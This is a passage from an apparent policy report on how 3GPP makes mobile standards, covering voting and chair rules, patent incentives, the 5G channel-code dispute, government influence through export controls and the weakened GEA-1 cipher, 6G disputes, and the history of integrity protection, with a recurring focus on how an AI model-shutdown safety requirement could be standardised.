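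No company holds many of these chair posts. After the 2025 elections, Samsung held three of the 18 chairs of 3GPP's three plenaries and 15 working groups, Huawei and InterDigital held two each, and 11 other members held one each (3GPP, 2025). China Mobile also had two if its design institute, which 3GPP lists separately, is included. InterDigital, which earns its money mainly by licensing patents, chairs one of the main radio groups.

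3GPP's *Working Procedures* limit how many of a group's leaders can come from the same company or region. The chair and vice chairs should not belong to the same corporate group, meaning companies that share consolidated accounts. A working group has a chair and up to two vice chairs, and no more than two of them may have the same home region, which is roughly the region where their corporate group has its headquarters. If a region has held more than one of these posts for four years running, it can hold only one for the next four. The regional rules took effect in February 2025, after ETSI raised the issue in a proposal on leadership balance, which is listed in What the Spec's document search.

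All of these limits lapse when no other candidate is available. They apply within each group, so they don't stop one company from chairing several groups, as Samsung does. For the plenaries, the Project Co-ordination Group can also refuse to appoint a winner if there is a severe imbalance between companies or regions.

A chair who has served two consecutive terms can stand again only if nobody else has come forward by a deadline shortly before the election. In 2025, Jacob John of Motorola Mobility won a sixth term as chair of RAN5, the device-testing group. The group's work is essential, but apparently few people want to chair it.

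Winning a chair takes fewer votes than passing a technical proposal. A candidate needs 71% of the votes to win on the first ballot, but in a run-off between two candidates the one with more votes wins. A coalition with just over half the votes can therefore choose the chair, who judges consensus, even though it could not win a vote on its own technical proposal.

### What it takes to block a proposal

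A large company can hold several memberships, through subsidiaries and through different Organizational Partners, and each membership has a vote. Since February 2024, 3GPP's voting tool has enforced a limit of 16 votes per ballot for each corporate group, with at most eight through any one partner.

A proposal needs 71% of the votes cast, so it fails if more than 29% are against it. Two corporate groups at the cap have 32 votes between them. If both vote against a proposal and everyone else votes in favour, it fails when 110 votes are cast, because 78 of 110 is 70.9%. It passes when 111 are cast, because 79 of 111 is 71.2%.

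| Corporate groups at the cap, all opposed | Votes against | Largest ballot they can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 55 |
| 2 | 32 | 110 |
| 3 | 48 | 165 |

In a bigger ballot, two groups at the cap would need allies to defeat a proposal. If 200 members vote, it takes 59 votes to defeat one, so the two groups would need 27 more from other members.

The attendance rules make 16 votes expensive to keep, but a corporate group could do it by sending six people to each meeting. A delegate can represent only one member at a meeting, but a member keeps its vote if it attends one face-to-face meeting in three, so the six could represent different members each time. Three of them could cast all 16 votes, since each member present can carry five proxies. The *Working Procedures* mention that proxies help a large company with several memberships to co-ordinate its position. An online meeting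 would disrupt this arrangement, because proxies do not count there and absent members lose their votes sooner.

Members have good reasons to avoid voting. A vote gives a chip maker with thousands of radio engineers the same weight as a firm with two, and it rewards companies for collecting memberships. The companies that lose also still have to build the product. A standard for connecting equipment is of little use if a major manufacturer implements it late or badly, so the majority usually gains by changing the text until that manufacturer can accept it. Under the rules, votes should therefore take place face to face, where people can still reach a deal informally.

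A company that keeps objecting can therefore get concessions without a vote. But it loses goodwill by doing so, and it will want the same people's support for something else when they meet again in a few weeks.

The public register of working agreements gives some idea of how often objectors succeed. It has 60 entries from 2011 to August 2024. Nobody challenged 37 of them, and in seven more the objectors gave up. Seven ended in a compromise. The remaining nine entries record a vote, and objectors won five of those. (Two of the four they lost look like the same dispute entered twice.)

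Objectors changed the result in 12 of 60 cases and won more than half of the recorded votes. In March 2019 the radio plenary approved three change requests about how a base station triggers channel measurements, over the objections of just two companies. Three months later a vote overturned the agreement, so the two had found enough support to keep the majority below 71%. The register probably understates the power of objectors, because it leaves out every case where the majority gave way before the chair declared anything.

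### Patents as a reason to take part

Patents are a large part of why companies pay the high cost of sending dozens of engineers around the world. A standard-essential patent covers something that anyone implementing the standard must use, so if 3GPP adopts a company's patented method, every phone maker needs a licence. A ten-cent royalty on a billion phones a year would bring in $100 million. UKTIN (2024), a British telecoms innovation network, lists licensing income among the advantages of taking part in standards work.

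3GPP does not set royalties. Its members should declare as early as possible any patents they believe may be essential, and the regional partners encourage them to offer licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A company can also use its patents defensively, by trading licences with rivals instead of paying them royalties.

GSM, the second-generation standard, showed how much patents could matter. Leiponen (2005), in *Clubs and Standards*, describes research by Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen on how European telecoms companies had relied on gentlemen's agreements to license essential patents cheaply or for free. Motorola took patents more seriously and, with partners including Nokia and Ericsson, kept Japanese equipment makers largely out of the European GSM market in the early 1990s. Leiponen also cites preliminary results from Gandal and colleagues, in which standards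 work tended to come before patenting. If this holds generally, taking part in standards work helps companies work out what to patent, as well as letting them promote finished inventions.

A company can earn royalties when its patented technique is written into the standard. It has much less reason to propose a safety requirement that competitors can meet in any way they like, since they would owe it no royalties. It might still propose a protection that only its own patented method could provide, but its rivals would then have good reason to resist.

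### The 2016 contest over 5G's channel codes

The best-known fight in 3GPP's recent history was over error correction. Radio noise corrupts some of the bits a phone receives, so the transmitter uses a channel code to add extra bits, calculated from the data, that let the receiver find and repair the errors. 3G and 4G used turbo codes for data, but 5G needed decoders that could work at up to 20 gigabits per second without using too much power or chip area.

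The two main candidates to replace turbo codes were low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes and polar codes. LDPC codes, which date from the 1960s, check many small groups of bits in parallel, which suits long blocks of data at high speed. Polar codes send data in the bit positions that the code makes most reliable and fill the others with values the receiver already knows. According to Clarke's *Huawei honours Turkish professor for 5G polar codes*, Erdal Arıkan published the idea in 2008 and Huawei saw its potential in 2010.

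In August 2016 the chair of RAN1, the group that designs the radio signal, wrote that the group would choose a code for mobile broadband data at its October meeting in Lisbon, and asked companies to agree on the technical observations behind the decision (notes quoted in AccelerComm and others, *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data*, 2016). Two days before the meeting, Huawei (2016) announced that a field trial with polar codes had reached 27 gigabits per second and claimed that the codes could serve all three main uses of 5G.

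Companies came to Lisbon with four main proposals: LDPC alone, polar alone, and LDPC combined with either turbo or polar codes. More than two dozen organisations backed LDPC, including Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia and Intel. Huawei and many other Chinese companies wanted polar codes. A smaller group that included Ericsson, LG and Orange had doubts about both. Its paper, AccelerComm and others' *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), called polar codes a significant risk because nobody had yet built a commercial product with them, and noted concerns about making LDPC flexible enough. Sony signed both that paper and the one backing LDPC, so signatures are only a rough guide to what a company wants.

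The agreed observations did not settle much. A Chinese blog post, *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容* ("The content of the polar code proposal promoted by Huawei"), reproduces some of them. One, based on a Huawei paper, was that a polar decoder could process blocks of any length within 16 microseconds. Another, based on a Qualcomm paper, was that an LDPC decoder could do the same.

In Lisbon the group chose LDPC for data blocks longer than 1,024 bits and put off the rest. In Reno in November, it chose LDPC for the short data blocks as well, and polar codes for the control channel, which carries instructions for when and how a phone receives its data. Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), written by analysts who attended, described the result as "an agreement of sorts" and left open whether to call it eleventh-hour harmony or rock-paper-scissors.

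The split makes technical sense, because LDPC works well on long blocks and polar codes on the short messages of a control channel. It also gave each camp something, and it is hard to tell how much each reason mattered. Torsten Gerpott, an academic, told DW that the two codes were just different approaches to the same sort of thing.

LDPC gained more, since the data channel carries nearly everything a user downloads. But every 5G phone also has to decode the control channel, which uses polar codes, so Huawei got its favoured technology into all its competitors' phones and base stations. The broadcast channel also uses polar codes, according to ABI Research's *5G NR coding schemes*. By June 2017, Qualcomm had added polar codes to the LDPC codes in its 5G prototype (Qualcomm, 2017). Companies usually license patents in large bundles, so there is no good estimate of what either code earned.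 3GPP's study of 6G still takes both codes as its baseline.

Members can also settle a number by averaging their proposals. In 2014 a group working on GSM could not agree on some performance figures. According to the register of working agreements, it averaged all the companies' proposals, then averaged that result with the second most lenient proposal. Nobody challenged the agreement. If five companies proposed limits of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 milliseconds for the rule about stopping a model, this method would give 35 milliseconds. The method is a sensible way to settle radio performance figures, but it would be worrying for a safety limit because it favours lenience and takes no account of how much delay would be harmful.

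### What researchers have measured

Most published figures on influence in standards bodies measure participation. The consultancy Strategy Analytics ranked companies in 5G standards work partly by how many chairs, vice chairs and rapporteurs they supplied. Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, Qualcomm and China Mobile ranked highest, according to MacTech's *Infrastructure giants lead 5G standardization* (2020). Those five are probably influential, but the ranking would be the same if other members had weakened every proposal the five made.

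Participation is easy to count, and it is usually very concentrated. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) studies the World Wide Web Consortium, which also works by consensus, and finds that 20 of its 397 organisations (5%) supplied half of all the representatives in its members-only groups. The researchers acknowledge that writing, editing and chairing may matter as much as the number of representatives.

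*Unpacking 3GPP standards* (Baron and Gupta, 2018) provides the fullest public data set on 3GPP. It covers membership, attendance, chairs, work items, contributions and votes, so other researchers can compare companies' inputs with the results. Gupta worked at Qualcomm, as did a co-author of an earlier version of the paper (Baron, Gupta and Roberts, 2015). These ties are relevant when reading any conclusion about who controls 3GPP, though they are no reason to distrust the counts.

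Aija Leiponen, an economist at Cornell, came closer to measuring influence itself in a 2005 study of whether 3GPP accepted firms' requests and proposals. Some 3GPP members also belonged to dozens of outside industry associations and technical forums, where they could build support and settle the main trade-offs before a proposal reached 3GPP. Firms whose proposals succeeded tended to belong to more of these groups, even after she controlled for size, patents, industry and private alliances. The data covered a single period, so she could not tell whether membership helped firms succeed or successful firms joined more groups.

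Her later work followed firms over time. *Competing through cooperation*, a working paper later published as Leiponen (2008), reports that taking part in outside consortia significantly increased a firm's contributions to new specifications. Once the firm had become central in the committees, it could influence the outcome further through change requests. This is better evidence, although a firm with a good new technology would probably join more consortia, write more papers and succeed more often even if the consortia did not help it.

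Industry consortia also seem to affect whose inventions end up in the standard. *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia* (Delcamp and Leiponen, 2012) examined the membership of 32 wireless consortia from 2000 to 2005 and found that firms that met in them were significantly more likely to cite each other's patents in later patents essential to the 3G standard. Most of this activity falls outside 3GPP's own rules, so someone who checked only whether 3GPP's meetings were fair would miss the earlier meetings where companies agreed on the proposal.

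Other results fit less well with the idea that a few firms dictate terms. Leiponen found that most 3GPP members do not try to influence the standard and probably attend to learn what the leading companies are planning. Bar and Leiponen (2014) found that firms were more likely to put their names to a new work item when their technology differed from that of the company that proposed it, which suggests that they wanted access to knowledge they lacked. Newcomers can also improve their position. Schott et al. found that Chinese firms strengthened their collaboration in 3GPP after the shift from 3G to 4G, mostly with partners in the Asia-Pacific region.

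A 1990 study by Weiss and Sirbu, which Leiponen summarises, examined how standards committees chose between competing technologies. Proposals were more likely to succeed when the firms behind them were larger, had more buying power or submitted more papers. Technical superiority made no significant difference. The study predates 3GPP, and technical superiority is hard for outsiders to measure, but the result gives some reason to doubt that the best argument wins.

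### Whether rivalry protects everyone else

Defenders of 3GPP can reply that no firm can capture the process, because its largest members are one another's fiercest competitors and would stop any firm that tried. A good deal of evidence supports this. Equipment makers were reluctant to adopt CDMA, Qualcomm's second-generation technology, because Qualcomm alone controlled it and wanted licensing revenue. In 2016 neither Huawei nor Qualcomm got everything it asked for, and each faced experts eager to find faults in its simulations.

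Rivalry works in these cases because one firm's gain is another's loss. Suppose instead that someone proposes an independent check that a phone has stopped running a model, at a cost of 50 cents per phone. Every phone maker would pay, and none would gain an advantage over the others. Even if no company conspired against it, the proposal would fail if fewer than four members put their names to it or if nobody assigned an engineer to write the text.

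However, a requirement seldom costs every company exactly the same, and a company that would pay less than its rivals may sponsor it. A chip maker that already had the necessary circuit might support the check because its competitors would have to redesign their products, much as DuPont supported limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Mobile operators might support it too, since they buy network equipment and sell phones but make neither. Rivalry helps least when a protection costs every manufacturer about the same and benefits people who are not 3GPP's customers.

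Limits on stray radio emissions come fairly close to this, and 3GPP has adopted strict ones over objections. In early 2012 a dispute over one such limit was holding up a new frequency band. Most members accepted −53 dBm in any 6.25 kHz slice of spectrum, or about five billionths of a watt, to protect existing radio systems on nearby frequencies. A minority kept opposing the limit, and the plenary confirmed it by vote. In 2014 the radio requirements group restricted phones' transmission power near public-safety radio despite a sustained objection from Qualcomm, and nobody challenged the decision.

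These cases show that 3GPP can impose a costly protection for outsiders, but competition between members is probably not the reason. The dispute over the 2012 limit was the last obstacle to approving the band, so anyone who wanted to sell equipment for it had a reason to settle. 3GPP must also include regulators' requirements for a region as options, and its groups should not debate whether to do so. Finally, the members were arguing about a quantity any competent laboratory can measure.

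A more general appeal for protection had less effect in June 2026. Ten public bodies sent the Singapore plenary a paper about designing 6G to be secure from the start. *What the meeting actually did*, from What the Spec, reports that the plenary noted the first version and that the revised version was marked withdrawn by the end of the meeting. Plenaries note many papers, so this doesn't necessarily mean that any company opposed the idea. To turn it into a requirement, someone would still have to find four members to support a work item and pay engineers to write the text.

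## How governments gain influence through standards

States have no votes as states in 3GPP. The ten public bodies that sent a paper on 6G security to the Singapore plenary had at most the formal power of ten companies. Governments still add a good deal to mobile standards, and sometimes get provisions weakened, because they have powers outside the meetings that companies lack. They pass laws, license spectrum, control exports and own some of the operators.

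Governments used to be directly in charge of mobile standards. *From 2G TO 3G*, a history of these standards, describes how European states and their telephone administrations negotiated the agreement behind GSM. Once ETSI took over the work, those administrations and the national champions they backed were no longer the main actors.

### Requirements that 3GPP has to include

A government's most direct remaining route to influence is an article in 3GPP's *Working Procedures*. Under this article, a regulatory requirement specific to a country or region "shall be included" in the specifications as an option, and the groups should not debate whether to include it.

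If India's regulator required phones to stop running a machine-learning model within 50 milliseconds of an order from the network, 3GPP would have to include that as an option for India, even if the same companies had blocked it as a general rule. The companies could still argue about the drafting, including the signal strength for the test and whether a confirmation message counts as proof. Those details largely determine how strict the rule is. Phones sold elsewhere would not have to comply, but a chip maker that had built the function for a market as large as India might find it cheaper to leave it in every phone.

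The article covers only regulatory requirements, so a government can't rely on it for something it only recommends. It applies whether a requirement protects users or exposes them.

Lawful interception is the best precedent for a costly feature that customers did not ask for. Many countries require operators to be able to give the police a copy of a suspect's calls and data. Governments, law enforcement agencies, operators and equipment vendors all sit on an ETSI committee for this, according to Help Net Security's *EU cybersecurity standards are at risk if supplier ban passes*. Phone buyers don't pay extra for interception, and offering it gives a vendor no advantage over rivals. But operators that need it to run a network legally would rather buy one standard version than a different one in each country. Laws in enough countries could probably create the same demand for an AI safety feature.

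### Membership, money and spectrum

A public agency can join 3GPP on the same terms as a company, which gives it one vote and, more usefully, the right to submit papers and raise objections. Intergovernmental organisations can join as advisers. The body that co-ordinates lighthouses and other aids to navigation joined as a Market Representation Partner in November 2025, and 3GPP expects it to bring in coastal states' ministries.

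Governments can also make attendance cheaper. *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* (2021), from the Washington think tank ITIF, urged Congress to let companies count standards work towards their research tax credit. India has hosted meetings, including a week of radio working groups in Bengaluru in August 2025 that drew more than 1,500 experts. 3GPP congratulated its Indian partner, TSDSI, and the telecoms ministry on the event. Local engineers can attend such a meeting for the price of a train ticket, which matters because people who follow 3GPP meetings online cannot object.

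Every government also has influence through spectrum, because operators need its permission to transmit. A government could license a 6G band only to operators whose equipment passed a particular safety test, and public buyers could put the same condition in their contracts. Either step could change 3GPP's specifications indirectly, because operators would ask their suppliers for any feature needed to pass the test, and four of these companies could sponsor a work item on it.

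States make the decisions in the ITU. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) explains that the ITU's radio arm sets the requirements for each mobile generation and 3GPP then writes the specifications. Governments also allocate frequencies at the ITU by treaty, at conferences every three or four years. The requirements give governments only limited control because they are abstract. ITIF says that most of those involved correctly assumed the ITU would accept what 3GPP submitted for 5G. For example, the ITU could require that a 6G network be able to stop any model it runs, but 3GPP's members would decide what counted as stopping.

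### How export rules weakened a cipher

In 1998 ETSI's security experts designed the cipher GEA-1 to encrypt traffic between phones and the network on GPRS, the data service that gave many people their first mobile internet connection. The design brief specified a 64-bit key and a cipher that was "generally exportable" under the export restrictions of the time, and as strong as possible within that limit.

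The GPRS cipher GEA-1 uses a 64-bit key, which has about 18 billion billion possible values, too many for an ordinary eavesdropper to try. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues obtained the secret design from an anonymous source and found that an attacker needed only about a trillion steps, 17 million times fewer, which amounts to 40 bits of security (*Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, 2021). The way the cipher used the key to set its starting state left far fewer possible states than there should have been. The researchers then generated a million random variants of the relevant components, and none came close to losing as much security.

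The cipher's weakness and the written export requirement are facts. Beierle and colleagues infer from them that somebody weakened the cipher on purpose, and the inference is strong. Amzaleg and Dinur also write that the designers "presumably" hid the flaw intentionally, in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*.

It is harder to say why they would have chosen 40 bits. A French decree of 1998 used the same threshold, exempting ciphers from authorisation if an attacker could try every key in 2⁴⁰ attempts. But that exemption covered use and import, not export, and the decree separately exempted ordinary mobile phones whatever their key length. ETSI's requirements do not specify which restrictions mattered, who picked the figure, or how many people in the six organisations involved knew about it.

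ETSI has been open about a similar arrangement for TETRA, a radio system for police and other critical services. ETSI (2023) said in a statement that national security agencies helped to specify the system's security and that export regulations determine the strength of its encryption.

Evaluators concluded in 1998 that GEA-1 gave adequate protection against eavesdropping, and phones using it worked normally because both ends ran the same weak cipher. Two researchers showed in 2011 that GPRS was easy to intercept, and ETSI banned GEA-1 from phones in 2013, fifteen years after it was designed. Its successor, GEA-2, came about a year after GEA-1, when export rules had eased. Beierle and colleagues found no deliberate flaw in GEA-2 but broke it too, with an attack that needs much more known data than the one on GEA-1. After they contacted ETSI, it decided that phones should drop GEA-2 too, according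 to Ruhr University Bochum (2021).

### Keeping companies out of the room

Export controls can also affect who speaks at a meeting. On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so anyone sending it American goods, software or technology needed a licence. An American engineer who explained an unpublished design in front of a Huawei delegate might have been exporting technology. Six days later the department issued a temporary licence that covered work on 5G standards, and it extended that licence until August 2020.

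The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control bureau, describes what followed in its July 2024 rule, *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*. A June 2020 rule let companies share low-level technology with Huawei in standards organisations, but companies said its definitions discouraged them from taking part. The 2020 rule also did not cover other listed firms. American companies stopped sharing information in some international bodies because those firms were present, and standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet.

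Some organisations relied on openness instead. In its *Statement regarding standardization activities* (2020), Ecma International stressed that it makes public any technology its members share in its work.

In September 2022 the bureau extended the permission to most listed companies and added some cryptographic technology. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove said the rule gave commenters virtually everything they had asked for. The rule still left a gap in coverage, because the bureau had listed more than 400 entities under other provisions since 2020. The 2024 rule closed that gap by removing low-level technology from the export regulations when a company releases it for a standard that is public or intended to be public. The bureau concluded that losing American participation was a far bigger threat to national security than letting listed companies see such technology.

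This account relies heavily on comments from organisations that wanted looser rules, and the bureau does not count the papers that companies withheld or the meetings they missed. Any harm to 3GPP does not seem to have lasted. American firms hold five of its 18 chairs, and it met in Dallas and Baltimore in late 2025. But one comment to the bureau is relevant to safety, because it warned that listed companies might not disclose the security vulnerabilities they discovered if they were shut out.

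The European Union is considering a similar measure. Its proposed Cybersecurity Act 2 would let the Commission designate countries as a cybersecurity concern and classify suppliers under their control as high-risk. Those suppliers would lose access to EU funding, public procurement and standards work, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). Article 100(4)(a) would exclude them from drafting, consultation and decisions on European cybersecurity standards. ETSI opposes the clause and points to the American experience. It also warns that a supplier barred in Europe could still shape the international version of the same standard at the ITU, ISO or IEC. The German standards body, DIN (2026), accepts the security concern as legitimate but discusses the clause under the heading of unnecessary barriers.

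The clause concerns cybersecurity standards, so it would probably not affect most of 3GPP's radio work. A Chinese company could also still take part in 3GPP through the Chinese partner, CCSA. The clause is not yet law. Member states have raised concerns about the framework, and a provisional timetable seen by Tar and Newman (2026) schedules the European Parliament's vote for March 2027.

A 2022 EU regulation changed who decides in ETSI. Only national standards bodies from the EU and its close partners may now accept the Commission's requests for standards or give final approval to harmonised standards. ITIF's *How the EU Is Using Technology Standards as a Protectionist Tool* (2022) argues that this kind of nationalism will produce worse standards, because the experts who develop a technology are often best placed to write its standard. The reform is much milder than a ban, however, since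 companies can still draft the text.

### China's part in 3GPP

By October 2021 China had 185 of 3GPP's 764 members, more than any other country, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Chinese organisations also held 20 chair or vice-chair posts, compared with 12 for the United States and seven for South Korea.

The list of officers that 3GPP published after the 2025 elections shows a similar pattern. Companies with headquarters in China hold 19 of the 56 posts (five of the 18 chairs and 14 of the 38 vice chairs). This count leaves out Motorola Mobility, which belongs to the Chinese company Lenovo. State-owned firms hold ten of the 19 posts. China has the largest share, but there is little sign that its share has grown since 2021.

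3GPP's voting rules do not seem to address state ownership. The Chinese state ultimately owns China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, but they publish separate accounts, so each presumably counts as its own corporate group with its own cap of 16 votes. In 2021, though, all 185 Chinese members together made up only 24% of the membership, too few to block a proposal if everyone voted.

Some American politicians suspect that the Chinese government directs these companies. ITIF describes the accusation that Chinese delegates vote as a bloc for their government's preferred outcome because they expect punishment if they don't. ITIF thinks China wants to dominate future industries and is willing to subvert rules to do so, but when it looked at patents, papers and posts in 3GPP, it found no immediate cause for concern. Conflict was rare and outcomes mostly appeared fair. It advised the American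 government against co-ordinating American companies in response, partly because that might push China towards its own standards bodies.

In a 2026 patent ranking, state-backed China Mobile and CICT, the parent of another frequent participant, CATT, did well on contributions to standards but less well on the value of their patents (MLex, 2026). This would fit with the state paying the companies to take part in standards work. But China Mobile might also have commercial reasons, since it makes its money by running networks and mainly needs equipment that suits them.

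A better test of state direction would use cases where Chinese companies' interests conflict. Huawei collects patent royalties, while Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo sell large numbers of phones and have to pay for the patents in them. If the phone makers regularly supported Huawei's patented techniques over cheaper ones that worked equally well, state direction would become the more likely explanation. Chinese companies' support for polar codes in 2016 does not show whether the state directed them, because they may have expected to benefit from the technology. State direction and commercial interest are also compatible, as a government can pay for companies to attend standards meetings and then leave them to pursue their own profits.

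### Disputes over 6G in late 2026

Mobile standards have split along national lines before. The United States used CDMA while Europe required GSM. China later promoted its own third-generation standard, TD-SCDMA, according to ITIF. Companies had to build different equipment for different markets. For 5G, the world settled on essentially one set of specifications.

That arrangement still holds for 6G. 3GPP approved its first 6G work item in Fukuoka in March 2026, a step that GSMA's *6G Progress Report* (2026) calls the start of formal 6G standardisation. In June, 3GPP set the timetable for Release 21, which will contain the first 6G specifications. The open disputes are about what those specifications should include.

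One disagreement in 3GPP is about how operators should move from 5G to 6G. In September the operators' group NGMN asked for a single main path, in which 5G and 6G share the same spectrum during the changeover. Anyone proposing another path would have to show that it met a need the main one could not, TeleSemana's *La 6G entra en la hora de las decisiones* (2026) reports. 3GPP failed to agree, with European manufacturers on one side and Huawei on the other. Muñoz's *El 6G se atasca por la falta de acuerdo* (2026) reports that 3GPP kept several alternatives open and postponed the decision until its December meeting in Boston. That meeting starts on 7 December. The industry still expects commercial 6G around 2030.

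Another dispute is about where AI belongs in the core network. Tomás (2026) reports in *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses* that 3GPP is considering whether to build AI into existing network functions, give it a separate domain or adopt a design based on AI agents. The choice could affect safety, because a separate domain might give an operator one place to log or stop every model, whereas AI spread across many vendors' functions would need a control in each.

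Spectrum is also contested, and Martha Suarez, who heads the Dynamic Spectrum Alliance, says bands for exclusive use are getting harder to find, which makes sharing more important (Tomás, 2026, *6G spectrum sharing gains importance as testing complexity rises*). Her group promotes sharing, so it has a stake in this claim, but if she is right, regulators will have to write more technical conditions into their licences.

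In *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says*, Tomás (2026) reports that the analyst Téral thinks these disputes could fragment the standard. ABI Research, in *6G After MWC26 Barcelona Signals a Shift from Vision to Influence*, considers apparent fragmentation normal at this stage because companies are still developing rival proposals. ABI's view seems more plausible for now. The quarrel over migration could lead to a single standard with too many options, which would be expensive and hard to test but much less serious than two incompatible standards. A split would become more likely if governments began to exclude each other's companies from the standards work.

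The main powers are handling 6G standards differently. Under a 2023 strategy, US policy is to leave the work to companies and remove obstacles to their participation. The EU is considering tighter limits on who may participate, and India has brought standards meetings to its cities. China combines a large presence in 3GPP with an active role in the ITU, where 25 of its experts are chairs or vice chairs, according to the Chinese government (2026). It also promotes its patents, and a report by a Chinese academy credits it with 40.3% of the world's 6G patent applications (Fan (2025), *China world leader in 6G patent applications*). That share is weak evidence of influence over the standard, since nobody can know which patents will be essential until 3GPP has written it.

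### Adding a safety requirement, or removing one

The regional-options rule looks like the best route for a government that wants a safety requirement in a mobile standard, because it avoids the need for consensus or a commercial sponsor. The government first has to pass a rule precise enough for engineers to test. It would also benefit from sending its own experts to the working group so that companies do not draft a weak test. It could then use spectrum licences and public contracts to give operators a reason to want the feature. The ITU could endorse a broad principle, but it is poorly suited to agreeing on a specific number.

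A government could also use the same rule to remove protection, by requiring an option that switches off a safeguard on its territory. 3GPP's groups would not be supposed to debate the requirement. The function might then sit unused in phones worldwide, where an attacker could try to activate it. Its existence would at least be public, because 3GPP publishes its specifications.

Export controls are more worrying because the damage can be invisible. GEA-1 had a 64-bit key, as the brief required, and testing whether two phones worked together would not have revealed the flaw. An AI safety test could fail in the same way if a government pressed for a lenient pass mark or easy test cases and the committee kept the details secret. Publishing the test and letting outsiders attack it would be a good defence, but a weaker one if the outsiders most likely to find the flaw worked for companies that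 another government had shut out.

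## How security protections fared in earlier mobile standards

The GPRS cipher GEA-1 was deliberately weakened, probably because of export rules. Companies can also leave a protection out of a standard without any government asking them to, because it would take up too much bandwidth, processing power or engineers' time. Most of the people a security feature protects are phone users, who do not attend the standards meetings. For these reasons, security is the closest precedent in 3GPP for an AI safety requirement.

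3GPP has a mixed record on preventing attackers from altering users' data over the air. It left this protection out of 4G. In 2020 it required 5G phones to support the protection fully, but it still lets operators leave it off. 3GPP has also written security tests for network equipment, which manufacturers take voluntarily.

### Why 4G left out integrity protection

Encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading data, but it doesn't necessarily stop someone from changing it. Mobile networks typically encrypt by combining each bit of data with a bit from a secret, random-looking stream. If an attacker flips a bit of the encrypted signal, the same bit flips in the decrypted data. An attacker who knows part of a message, such as its destination address, can therefore change that part without the key.

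Integrity protection prevents this. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from each packet of data and attaches the code to the packet. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the packet if the codes differ.

When 3GPP's security group drew up requirements for 3G, the draft already said that it must be possible to protect user traffic against unauthorised modification. In *R99 CR to 21.133* (1999), the group kept that sentence but added a note saying it assumed that the cipher alone gave basic protection and that any application needing more would provide its own. Nobody had to build anything to meet the requirement.

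3GPP looked more closely at integrity protection for user data in 4G, and its *Rationale and track of security decisions in Long Term Evolved (LTE) RAN* (2009) gives overhead as the main reason for leaving it out. A compressed voice packet might be 45 bytes long, so a 16-byte integrity code would make it 35% bigger and an 8-byte code 17.5% bigger. More than half of all internet packets were even shorter, at about 40 bytes or less. Thorsten Holz, one of the researchers who later attacked 4G, told eeNews Europe that the extra bytes would have made data transmission expensive for operators, so integrity protection seemed expendable.

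The same 3GPP report described how an attacker could change a packet's destination and redirect a user's traffic without breaking the cipher. It said that including integrity protection would be "prudent". The group nevertheless worked on the assumption that 4G would not have it, and the 4G specification eventually stated that user packets between phone and base station "shall not" carry it. Even an operator willing to pay for the protection could not have used it and complied with the standard.

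This decision was defensible when radio capacity was scarce and the attack was theoretical. But the report's discussion of user data calculates the overhead to half a percentage point and does not quantify the harm.

### What outside researchers found

In *Breaking LTE on Layer Two* (2019), Rupprecht, Kohls and colleagues carried out the kind of redirection that 3GPP had foreseen. They put their own radio equipment between an ordinary phone and a commercial 4G network, altered some of the encrypted traffic, and sent the phone to a website they controlled without breaking the connection.

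The experiment was easier than a real attack because the phone sat in a shielded box where it could not connect to anything else. A real attacker would also have to be near the victim. Ruhr-University Bochum, where three of the four researchers worked, pointed out that websites and apps with correctly configured HTTPS are adequately protected against this rerouting. This partly supports 3GPP's old argument that applications can provide their own security, although users are exposed whenever an application doesn't.

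The researchers also checked how much data the code would add. They give the worst case behind the 4G decision as a 4-byte code on a 45-byte packet, which adds 8.9%. In the web traffic they recorded, the average packet was 634 bytes long, so the same code would have added 0.63%. The figure for a whole network would be somewhat higher, because voice calls use smaller packets than web browsing. 3GPP's members could have measured this themselves once 4G was running.

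3GPP's security group responded that 5G was "in reasonable shape" against the attack but that early equipment might have limited support for integrity protection. A second attack, published in February 2020, made the problem look worse because it let an attacker impersonate a phone to the network and the network to the phone.

### How 5G came to require full support

The first 5G specifications, in Release 15, required phones to support integrity protection for user data. As Ericsson explains, manufacturers could choose whether that protection worked at full speed or only up to 64 kilobits per second. The lower rate is about that of a traditional digital phone call, while 5G's target is 20 gigabits per second. A manufacturer could therefore meet the requirement with protection that was too slow for ordinary use.

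After the second attack, GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, asked 3GPP to make full-rate support mandatory. Deutsche Telekom brought a change request to the security group's meeting in May 2020. 3GPP's *Minutes of UPIP discussion in SA3 #99* (2020), a draft by the Vodafone delegate who acted as rapporteur, is unusually frank and has a line headed "Blockers" under each paper.

Most of the resistance came from phone and chip makers. Qualcomm wanted the group to drop the request. In a related discussion, it argued that very fast uploads were a particular problem because the base station decides when a phone must send and leaves it little time to compute the codes. OPPO was willing to add some intermediate speeds, but Futurewei replied that this would create classes of phone with different levels of security. Samsung wanted more study and asked how the change would stop the attack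 if an operator had turned the protection off. Telecom Italia's delegate was "struggling to understand" why vendors would not give customers what they wanted. The minutes list Samsung and OPPO as the blockers, and the group did not pursue the request.

It is hard to judge how serious the performance problem was. *Decision on Mandatory Full-Rate Integrity Protection* (Rupprecht, 2020) reports that Deutsche Telekom complained in a paper for the next plenary that vendors had given no figures despite several requests. Broadcom and Huawei backed the operators, which suggests that integrity protection at full speed was feasible. Qualcomm and Samsung had proposed narrower measures for particular kinds of message, which ended up in a non-binding informative annex.

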